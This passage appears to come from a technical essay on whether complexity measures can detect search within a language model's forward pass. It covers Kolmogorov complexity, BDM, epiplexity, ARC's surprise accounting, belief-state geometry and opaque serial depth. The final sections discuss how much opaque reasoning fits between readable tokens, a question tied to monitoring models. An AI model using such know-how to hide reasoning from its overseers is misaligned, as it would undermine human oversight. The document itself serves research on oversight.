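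Testing whether an answer takes long to find but little time to check, as in Levin's search problems, would miss some searches and include some methods that don't search. The test rules out the hash chain, because the obvious way to check its output is to repeat the whole computation. But it also rules out the Searcher, because confirming that a candidate is the best of 1,024 means scoring the other 1,023. Solving a large system of linear equations passes the test, because it takes much longer than checking the solution, but the standard method eliminates one unknown after another without trying any candidates.

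## Can these complexity measures be estimated for a real network?

We could tell the Searcher from the Table by comparing each machine with the shortest program for its answers, but only because the example fixed all the lengths in advance. For a trained network, nobody knows the length of the shortest program, and no general method can find it. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) explains what this rules out and what remains possible.

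No program can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, we could write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity of at least a million bits. This second program would contain the calculator, a loop and the number one million, perhaps 10,000 bits in total. It would then be a 10,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Vitányi's theorem also rules out a calculator that works only on some infinite set of strings.

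One can still approximate the complexity from above by running all programs up to about the length of the string for a limited time and taking the length of the shortest one that prints it. This estimate falls as the time limit rises and eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. A computer can also produce a fairly short list of candidates that is certain to include a nearly shortest program, though nobody can tell in general which candidate it is.

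Lower bounds are much harder to get. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that every formal system of mathematics has a limit *L*, and the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above *L*, although nearly all strings do. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while leading AI models store terabytes.

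For the four machines, this means we can prove that a machine is wasteful, but not that it isn't. Writing down the Shortcut is enough to show that the Wasteful Shortcut does unnecessary work, and writing down the Searcher shows that the Table is longer than it has to be. To show that the Searcher needs its 1,024 evaluations, we would have to rule out every other short program, including those nobody has thought of.

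Logical depth, the running time of the fastest near-shortest program, is even harder to estimate because the error can go in either direction. If we overestimate the length of the shortest program, we admit longer and faster programs, and the estimate is too low. If we overlook a fast program, the estimate is too high. We also can't know how long to wait for the shortest program to finish. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) proves that any upper limit on this time grows faster than any computable function.

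*Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (2019) points out an error in the 2017 proof that one more bit of significance can drastically reduce a string's logical depth. The proof assumed that each string has only one incompressible program, which is false for computers in general. The argument still holds for reversible machines, which can run every computation backwards, and the 2019 paper uses them to recover a general result.

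### A constant larger than the answer

Complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages is guaranteed to change it by at most a constant, but *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that this constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. The guarantee also doesn't cover every language that can express all programs. Vitányi gives the example of a machine that accepts a program only if it is written out twice, which doubles every complexity.

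A billion 16-bit weights take up 16 billion bits, so a constant of a few thousand bits may not matter much for a whole network. But naming a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only 15.6 bits. Hibbard's trick with environments also works here. We can choose a language in which a one-bit program prints a token of our choice and every other program is only one bit longer. The complexity of one token therefore depends more on the language than on the model.

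### What a compressor shows

An ordinary compression program gives an upper bound on the length of a file's shortest description. If it shrinks a file to 5,000 bits, those bits and the decompressor together describe the file. A short description may still exist when the program fails to shrink the file, as one does for the Table's answers.

Vitányi considers compressors reasonable for natural data, assuming that such data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor can find, and nothing like the digits of π. We can't assume this about a network that might be searching. If it is searching, its answers may look patternless precisely because a short program had to run for a long time to produce them.

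### Scoring the weights in small squares

The Block Decomposition Method (BDM), introduced in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016), is meant to detect structure that compressors miss in small objects. It uses a catalogue that researchers compiled by running very small Turing machines, which are idealized computers. If a fraction *D* of the machines that halt print a certain pattern, its estimated complexity is −log₂ *D*. A pattern that one machine in 1,024 prints gets 10 bits. There are about 11 billion machines with four internal states and 27 trillion with five, so the catalogue covers only strings of up to 13 bits and squares of 4 by 4 bits. For a larger grid, one cuts it into such squares and calculates

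BDM = sum over distinct squares of (estimated complexity + log₂ of the number of copies).

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, applied this to small networks whose weights take only two values, so that each weight matrix is a grid of bits. Their 2025 preprint covered only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The later version has 50 combinations of network and dataset, with up to 200 training runs each. Throughout training, they compared the networks' training loss, or error on the training data, with the BDM of the weights and with the entropy of the same squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for some of the correlations:

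| Task | Weights | Loss and entropy | Loss and BDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 872 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Digits | 3,872 | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Digits | 21,632 | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Items of clothing | 3,872 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.30 to 0.46 |
| Activities from phone sensors | 4,544 | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Digits with shuffled labels | 3,872 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
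| Random inputs and labels | 3,872 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.79 |

BDM fell along with the loss, and on digits and clothing it tracked the loss better than entropy did. Sakabe and colleagues take this as support for the idea that learning is compression. They also point out that BDM loses its advantage when the network can only memorize the data, as in the last two rows.

In the last row, a network that memorizes random labels still shows a correlation of more than 0.7, so a falling BDM doesn't mean that the network has found a rule. Two smoothed quantities that both fall during training will correlate anyway. Entropy may also be a weak baseline. A network with 3,872 weights has only about 240 squares, each with 65,536 possible patterns. At the start of training almost every square is different, so the entropy is close to its maximum and hardly reacts to changes within a square. BDM does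 react, but perhaps only because some squares fill up with ones. Sakabe and colleagues leave comparisons with other measures, such as Lempel–Ziv compression, to future work.

Vitányi has a more basic objection to the catalogue. The theorem that links a pattern's frequency to its complexity has an error term, which Vitányi puts at much more than 100 bits, whereas the complexities in question are probably below 20. The error doesn't cancel when we follow the same network through training. BDM adds up the estimated complexities of the distinct squares, so an error of 100 bits per estimate adds 100 bits for each distinct square, and the number of distinct squares changes as the network learns. With an error that large, BDM would mostly count distinct squares, which is a statistical measure much like entropy.

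Even a perfect estimate of these measures would describe the network's weights, which are the same for every input, so at any given point in training the network would get the same score whether its next forward pass is easy or hard.

### Deleting steps from written reasoning

Wang and colleagues (2026) look at a model's chain of thought instead. To measure what they call Effective Logical Depth, they delete steps of the reasoning to see which ones were necessary. They apply the measure to prefix sums (the running totals of a list of numbers) and to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

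This measure applies to a written trace, and writing one step usually takes many forward passes. Padding doesn't raise the score, just as it doesn't raise Bennett's depth. But a step can also be unnecessary because the model does the same work internally. Suppose a model adds the list 3, 5, 2, 7 and writes the running totals 3, 8, 10 and 17. If someone deletes the 10 and the model still continues correctly from 8 to 17, it has probably added both 2 and 7 internally. A model that can do more work inside a forward pass needs fewer written steps, so it scores lower.

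One could use this in reverse, taking the longest gap a model can bridge as an estimate of how much work it does internally. For prefix sums, the estimate would be a number of additions. If the model bridged the gap in one pass, the estimate would apply to a single step, but it wouldn't measure search, because adding numbers in sequence isn't search.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues avoid uncomputability by limiting the observer's computing time. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with a time budget *T* can extract from data. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data *X* and run within the budget, let *P*\* be the one that minimizes

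|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

which is the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity, and the other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

The epiplexity and entropy of the Table's answers depend on the observer's time limit. An observer with time for all 1,048,576 evaluations of *f* can use the short program that prints the answers, so the epiplexity is about 2,200 bits and the entropy is zero. To an observer who doesn't have time for any, the answers look like 10,240 random bits with almost no structure. Finzi and colleagues prove something similar for cryptographic random number generators. A generator's output has a short program, but to any observer limited to polynomial time it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

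Since nobody can search through all programs, researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. The simpler method adds up, over all training tokens, how many more bits it took to encode each token when the network first processed it than it would take with the finished network. This sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The estimate isn't a rigorous bound, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and because the short program whose existence it suggests might exceed the time budget.

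A stricter method trains a student network on tokens that a teacher network generates. The KL divergence between teacher and student at each training step is approximately the number of bits needed to record that step, and the whole record is an actual program with a known running time. It is usually two to ten times slower than the simple method. The simple method's estimates are typically several times larger, but both methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

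In one test, networks had to predict a row of 64 bits after a fixed rule had updated it 48 times. One rule gave periodic patterns, with low entropy and low epiplexity. Another gave output that looked random, with maximal entropy and no epiplexity. A third, rule 54, gave complex but partly predictable patterns and had high epiplexity. For real data, text had more epiplexity than chess games, which had more than images. Over 99% of the information in the image dataset was random.

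Two further experiments bear more directly on search. In one, Finzi and colleagues hid *h* bits of a 32-bit row and trained a network to predict the row four updates later. The training compute it needed grew exponentially with *h*. They consider this consistent with a network that runs all 2^*h* possible rows through the rule and discards those that conflict with the output so far. Hiding a few bits also raised the epiplexity. Looping over more candidates takes hardly any more code, so the increase probably reflects machinery the network had to learn, and we can't infer the number of candidates from it.

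The other experiment compared networks that predicted the result of rule 54 directly with networks that wrote out intermediate rows. At small budgets, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks presumably learned more about the moving patterns that the rule creates. Above a certain budget, writing out the rows suddenly worked better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because simulating the rule step by step takes only a short program. Epiplexity can therefore be high when a network has learned shortcuts and low when it uses brute force, which is nearly the reverse of what a measure of search should show.

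Epiplexity describes a dataset relative to a budget that covers both training and use. The simple estimate has one term per token, which measures what a network learned from that token in training. One could also use a model's own answers as the data and measure how much compute an imitator needs before the answers stop looking random. An imitator would need almost no compute for the Shortcut's answers, but many evaluations of *f* for the Searcher's. The result would be an average over many passes, and there might always be a cleverer imitator that needs less compute. The result would also be the same for the Searcher and the Table.

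### Counting the selection in training

Surprise accounting, a method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), measures explanations of a model's behaviour. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be true or false, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate takes 1 bit. Such gates output "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits, remain. The best explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Checking that the gates match takes 23 bits in total and leaves no surprise about the outputs.

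ARC compares this total with the bits of optimization that went into selecting the model. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this full understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the idea to tiny trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has ten parameters, handles two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. Its explanation takes 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 bits for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 bits for two further pairs that agree to within about one part in 2,048.

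These 40 bits are an estimate of how much selection training performed, a quantity that Hubinger and colleagues assumed in their toy model. ARC argues the match is plausible, since training probably had to bring those coefficients so close together, but it doesn't measure the selection independently. The number of bits in the weights is an upper bound, which at 32 bits per parameter would be 320 bits, eight times the estimate. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but has not managed to explain one with 432.

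The Searcher works because it contains *f* and a suitable loop, which would be about 2,100 bits of surprise. The Table works because each of its 1,024 entries is right, which would be 10,240 bits. Both Shortcuts work because they copy the input, which would be about 50 bits, and the explanation can ignore the scores that the Wasteful Shortcut discards. This ranks the machines sensibly by how much selection it took to get them, with the Table first although it does no searching when it runs. The method adds nothing for one answer to one question, because leaving the answer unexplained takes 10 bits, far fewer than explaining the Searcher.

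### Scoring one forward pass directly

Suppose we want the shortest program that prints the model's next token, given the weights and the input. One candidate is "run the network", which has the same length for every input. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Finzi and colleagues count about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations, which adds 33.7 bits whatever the input.

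Naming the token directly takes fewer bits, as it did for a single answer to *f*, so no token can score more than 15.6 bits plus a constant that depends on the programming language. This limit is the same whether the model compares a thousand options during the pass or none.

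## What does computational mechanics measure in a model?

Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physicists' work on chaos, studies the smallest memory that can predict a sequence. Researchers can often work out this memory, but nobody can find the shortest program for a real network's answers. The field's central measure, statistical complexity, goes back to a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young. Language models learn by predicting sequences, so researchers have begun to look for this memory inside them.

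### Causal states

The golden mean process generates a random sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1, so two 0s never occur in a row.

There are 144 possible sequences of ten symbols under this rule, and the number grows exponentially with length, but a predictor doesn't need to remember which one occurred. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) puts two pasts in the same class if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. Crutchfield and Young call such a class a causal state. Here only the last symbol matters, so there are two causal states, one for pasts that end in 1 and one for pasts that end in 0.

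The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. From the first state, the golden mean process emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and moves to the second state, each with probability 1/2. From the second state it always emits a 1 and returns to the first. The epsilon-machine is the smallest machine that predicts as well as possible from the past. A larger machine could also track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, but it would predict no better.

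A process with few causal states can still depend on the distant past. In the even process, another example from Riechers and colleagues, the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. Two states are enough to generate it, but a run of 1s can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to determine whether the current run has had an odd or even number of 1s so far.

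### Three numbers for one process

The golden mean process enters its second state after half of its visits to the first, and always leaves it at once. It therefore spends two thirds of the time in the first state and one third in the second. Statistical complexity is the entropy of these proportions:

*C* = (2/3) × log₂(3/2) + (1/3) × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

This is the average amount of memory, in bits, that optimal prediction needs. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the causal state is known. It is 1 bit in the first state and zero in the second:

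*h* = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits per symbol.

The excess entropy *E* is the information that the past contains about the future. When only the last symbol matters for prediction, *E* equals the entropy of one symbol without any context minus the entropy rate. A third of the symbols are 0s, so the entropy of one symbol is also 0.918 bits, and *E* is about 0.25 bits. A predictor has to store 0.918 bits to get those 0.25 bits of information about the future. The larger machine that tracks odd and even runs stores 1.53 bits and predicts no better.

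Past flips of a fair coin don't help predict future ones, so the process has only one causal state, and its statistical complexity and excess entropy are both zero. Both are also zero for an endless string of 0s. Like logical depth, statistical complexity is low for both complete randomness and complete order.

We can also measure excess entropy from how a trained model's predictions improve with context. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several such processes, including the golden mean process with 0 and 1 swapped. During training, the loss at each position approached the theoretical minimum. With the probabilities used here, that minimum is 0.918 bits for the first symbol and 0.667 for every later one. Adding up how much the loss at each position exceeds the level it settles to at later positions gives the excess entropy, here 0.25 bits. For a well-trained model, however,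 this number is a property of the data, since any model that predicts equally well would have the same loss curve.

### Prompts as inputs

The golden mean process runs by itself, whereas a language model responds to prompts. In 2015 Barnett and Crutchfield extended the theory to systems with inputs, whose smallest predictive model is an epsilon-transducer. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, describe a transducer by the probabilities

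P(output *y* and next state *r*′, given input *x* and current state *r*).

The past now includes both inputs and outputs. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs, whatever inputs follow.

This extension gives a disappointing result: all four machines have a statistical complexity of zero. Each machine's output depends only on the current input, so all pasts are equivalent and the machine has only one causal state. The function *f* appears only in the transition probabilities, and statistical complexity doesn't measure the work of computing those.

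A language model that receives its whole context as the input to each forward pass also has only one causal state. If we instead treat each new token as the input and all earlier text as the past, the model has many causal states. But their entropy measures how many different contexts the model must distinguish, not how much work it does once it has the context.

### Belief states in a transformer

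A trained transformer must keep the information it needs for prediction somewhere in its activations. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted what form this information would take and then found it in that form.

They generated training data with hidden Markov models. In such a model, a hidden state changes at random and emits tokens, and an observer sees only the tokens. The best an observer can do is keep a belief state, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. When token *x* arrives, Bayes' rule changes the belief η to

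η′ = η *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η *T*⁽ˣ⁾),

where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting *x*.

Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Suppose the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The resulting state then emits its own token 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. Before any token arrives, each state has a probability of 1/3. After an A, the belief about the current state is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If a B follows, it becomes (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

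Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3 sequences. They recorded its residual stream, the 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to map these numbers to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

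In Mess3, different beliefs always give different predictions for the next token, so the network might have represented only those predictions. An experiment with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, rules this out. An observer of this process can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between belief states in the network matched the true distances with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept information useful only for predicting tokens after the next one, though the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to find it.

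They did not test whether the network actually updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form isn't inevitable.

Mess3 also shows a weakness of statistical complexity. It has infinitely many causal states, one for each reachable belief, and its statistical complexity is infinite. Yet three hidden states generate the data, and two dimensions are enough to represent the beliefs. In episode 36 of the podcast AXRP, Paul Riechers told Daniel Filan that the epsilon-machine matters less for understanding neural networks than how beliefs are updated. Studies of neural networks therefore tend to count dimensions instead of bits.

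### How one forward pass builds a belief

Bayes' rule handles tokens one after another, but attention handles them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers deal with this on Mess3. They found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token:

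P(*S*) + sum over tokens of [ P(*S*, given that token alone) − P(*S*) ],

where *S* is the current hidden state.

For the sequence AB, the correction for A has shrunk to 55% of its original size, because the hidden state may have changed since. The sum is (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the correct (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Over many sequences, these approximate beliefs form a different fractal from the correct beliefs, and the activations after the attention layer closely matched this fractal for a middle range of Mess3 settings. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, transformed it into nearly the correct one.

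The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If the hidden state tends to change at every step, a token's correction should alternate between positive and negative as the token gets further back in the sequence. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern. As expected, networks with one head performed worse on such data, and adding a second head solved the problem.

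Of all the work on belief states, this comes closest to describing what happens inside a single step. The network adds up vectors with weights that depend almost entirely on distance, then applies a nonlinear transformation to the sum. It never compares options, so a network can represent beliefs almost perfectly without doing any search.

### Larger processes and larger models

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. An ordinary hidden Markov model would need infinitely many hidden states to represent one of their processes, but the mathematics of a single quantum bit describes beliefs about it in two dimensions. The networks learned this compact form even though they ran on ordinary computers. The angles between belief states in the networks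 matched the theoretical ones with an R² of 0.99 or more.

The number of dimensions also depends on whether a network represents its beliefs about several processes jointly or separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five independent processes, so that each of 432 tokens encoded one symbol from every process. A joint belief about all five takes 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs less accurate than a joint one. Networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and used more only later.

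Ehrlich and colleagues extended this to pairs of transducers that respond to each other's outputs. A transformer trained on the combined sequence represented a belief about each transducer, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced one of these beliefs with one from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This did not work for every process they tried.

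In another of their experiments, hiding one agent's actions from the sequence raised the number of dimensions that optimal prediction needs from 8 to about 22, although the agents hadn't changed. The number can thus rise because the observer sees less, even if the system does no more than before.

All these networks were small, and researchers had trained them on the processes in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight language models without such training. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. In the last 5,000 positions, linear maps recovered the correct beliefs from the activations, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 in the best layer. Inserting a different belief moved the model's next-token prediction towards what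 that belief implied, while inserting an unrelated belief didn't.

This is good evidence that the finding isn't limited to toy networks, but the high R² values overstate how well the models track beliefs. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens. In a related test, activations from much simpler sequences also gave surprisingly high R² values for most of the processes. Balcells and colleagues couldn't tell whether an inserted belief affects predictions beyond the next token.

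### Memory without search, and search without memory

Even a perfect measurement of a model's beliefs would measure memory. Two examples show how far this can be from the amount of search.

Suppose a sequence of 1,023 zeros followed by a single 1 repeats forever. Predicting when the next 1 will come requires knowing the current position in the cycle. There are 1,024 equally likely positions, so the statistical complexity is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The excess entropy is also 10 bits, and the entropy rate is zero. But a counter is enough to produce the sequence. If the four machines received their 1,024 inputs in the same order repeatedly, their outputs would also form cycles, and each machine, whether it searched or copied, would score 10 bits.

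The opposite case is a pseudorandom generator that starts from a secret 128-bit key and applies a cryptographic hash function 1,024 times to produce each output bit. The output looks like coin flips to anyone who can't break the generator. Every past sequence of bits gives even odds for the next one, so the estimated statistical complexity is zero.

| Sequence | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Work per symbol |
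|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0 | 1 | one coin flip |
| Golden mean process | 0.918 | 0.667 | at most one coin flip |
| Cycle of 1,024 symbols | 10 | 0 | one step of a counter |
| Pseudorandom bits, as they appear without the key | 0 | 1 | 1,024 hashes |

The pseudorandom bits have an estimated statistical complexity of zero, but the true value is at least about 128 bits. The definition of a causal state sets no limit on the predictor's computing power, so an unlimited predictor could identify the key from a long enough past and then predict every bit. Different keys lead to different futures, so the causal state has to specify the key. But neither score measures how much computation the generator does per bit, because both would stay the same if it applied the hash function a million times per bit instead of 1,024.

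Statistical complexity measures the information a predictor carries from one step to the next, so it does not measure a search that happens between reading that information and producing an output. Suppose a model has to predict the moves of a chess program that considers only the current position. Positions that lead to the same play share a causal state, and every other position has its own. The statistical complexity depends on how varied the positions are. It would be the same whether the program looked twenty moves ahead or read the same moves from an enormous table.

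An extensive search doesn't need much memory either. The Searcher only has to keep its input, the number of the current candidate, and the best candidate so far with its score. With a million candidates instead of 1,024, it would do about a thousand times as many evaluations, but each candidate number would need only 10 more bits.

### Measuring the activations instead

We could apply the theory to a network's activations instead of its outputs. The work on belief states shows that activations contain information that doesn't appear in the next token, and they might also contain information about the model's search.

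This does make a difference for the four machines. Suppose each machine handles a stream of random inputs, and we record its complete internal state after every operation. Scoring a candidate or reading an entry counts as one operation. To predict the Searcher's next state, we need to know its input, which takes 10 bits, and how many candidates it has scored, which takes another 10. These also determine the best candidate so far, so the Searcher's statistical complexity is about 20 bits. The Table finishes in one operation and its next input is random, so its current state doesn't help predict its next state, and its statistical complexity is zero.

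This separates the two machines that give the same answers. But the Wasteful Shortcut also scores about 20 bits, as would a version of the Table that counts to 1,024 before each lookup. The extra bits come from the number of operations, whether or not the machine compares anything. In a standard transformer, every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, so this part of the score would be the same for every token.

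We could instead record the activations at one layer over many inputs and measure their entropy. A deterministic network can't create information, so this entropy can't exceed that of the inputs. With 1,024 equally likely inputs, the limit is 10 bits, and a machine that only copies its input reaches it.

Applying the theory to activations also requires choosing which variables to record and how finely to distinguish their values. Activations are numbers with many digits, so if every slight difference counts as a different state, almost every context has its own state, and the entropy mainly reflects how many contexts we sampled. In the belief-state experiments, the known hidden Markov model determined which differences mattered, but nobody has such a model for ordinary text.

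### Other information measures disagree

Statistical complexity is one of many measures of complexity based on information theory. *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines* (Kanwal, Grochow and Ay, 2017) compares four others in a network of five units, each either on or off, where every unit influences the next value of all the others. Three of these measures describe a single update of the whole network, so they are candidates for a per-step measure.

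- Multi-information is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole network. It measures how strongly the units depend on each other at one moment.
- Synergistic information is how much better the whole network's present state predicts its next state than each unit's present value predicts its own next value, summed over the units.
- Total information flow is the KL divergence between the real network and the closest one in which each unit depends only on its own previous value.
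- Geometric integrated information is similar, but the comparison network may also have dependencies between the units' new values.

Many researchers expect complexity to be highest between complete randomness and complete order. Kanwal and colleagues gradually reduced the noise in the network. When all connections had the same sign, total information flow and geometric integrated information rose and then fell, as expected. Multi-information kept rising. Synergistic information fell below zero, and a negative value is hard to interpret as an amount of complexity. In one network with connections of both signs, total information flow kept rising while geometric integrated information fell to zero.

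A smaller example shows why none of this measures search. Suppose two units hold random bits and swap them at every update. Each unit's old value gives no information about its new one, but the two old values together determine both new ones. The total information flow is 2 bits, the maximum for two units. If each unit keeps its own bit instead, the flow is zero. So a network can get the highest possible score by only moving information around, without comparing anything.

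Total information flow can also rise with the amount of stored information. Kanwal and colleagues stored random patterns one at a time in a nine-unit Hopfield network, a kind of network that can recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. On average, the flow increased as they added patterns when all units updated at the same time, but there was no clear trend when the units updated one after another.

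## How much reasoning fits into one forward pass?

A network's architecture limits how much reasoning it can do before it produces its next token. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many operations one after another. Researchers can calculate this limit without knowing what the network has learned. The size of the network's memory is a poor guide by comparison. Researchers can also test which problems a model solves when it has to answer immediately.

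### Operations that must happen in sequence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues base opaque serial depth on circuits, which break a calculation down into simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or picking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be the time the whole calculation takes.

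Adding up 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps. A circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 10 levels. Combining *n* numbers in this way takes log₂ *n* levels, rounded up. The researchers' worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
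| First hidden layer | multiply, apply an activation function | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers, apply an activation function | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and isn't vastly larger than the network. Without the size limit, a giant, shallow lookup table could replace even a very deep network. The nine levels are an upper bound, because nobody can search through all the possible circuits and another one might need fewer levels.

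Opaque serial depth measures only the longest path between two readable points, because people can read the tokens between passes. In a standard transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass. Deciding which points are readable is partly a matter of judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at a point alone, or whether training pushed that content to resemble human writing.

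They calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. *T* is the number of tokens in the context:

| Model | Depth | Depth at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 levels to the largest model, less than 0.2% of the total. The researchers also wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its weights for each token, and got 4,096 levels, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the mixture-of-experts model had only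 28 layers, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the experts.

The program computes these bounds from the architecture alone, so they are upper limits on what a network could do in one pass and don't measure what it does. An untrained network gets the same bound as a trained one. If Gemma 3 27B had learned only to repeat the last token, its bound would still be 11,662.

There is also a theoretical argument that limited depth restricts planning. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time have no shallow circuits, including planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions whose results are partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning within one pass. But the conjectures concern how depth must grow as problems get larger,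 so they don't show how large a problem fits into 11,662 levels.

All four machines have an opaque serial depth of 1, so this measure can't distinguish them. Each machine's output depends on one input number with 1,024 possible values, and a single gate may apply any such function to a number. The Searcher's evaluations of *f* can run in parallel, so with inputs too large for one gate, it would need only the depth of one evaluation plus about ten levels to compare the scores. The chain of 1,024 hashes described earlier would be far deeper.

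### A number that companies could report

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published its own version in 2026. It wants AI companies to disclose the depth of their models, so it chose a definition that people can apply before training starts. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Since a gate can do more, the depths are lower. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 under this definition, instead of 4,490. For a standard transformer, the approximate formula is

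depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ tokens + 17),

where width is the number of activations that represent each token in the main stream of the network, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Doubling the context adds 60 levels to this model and doubling the width adds 240, while doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

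Redwood Research treats a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human media, such as text or code, and nobody has since repurposed it to encode something else. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. This definition makes a model's depth easy to determine in advance, but a model with a low depth may still reason in text that no one can follow.

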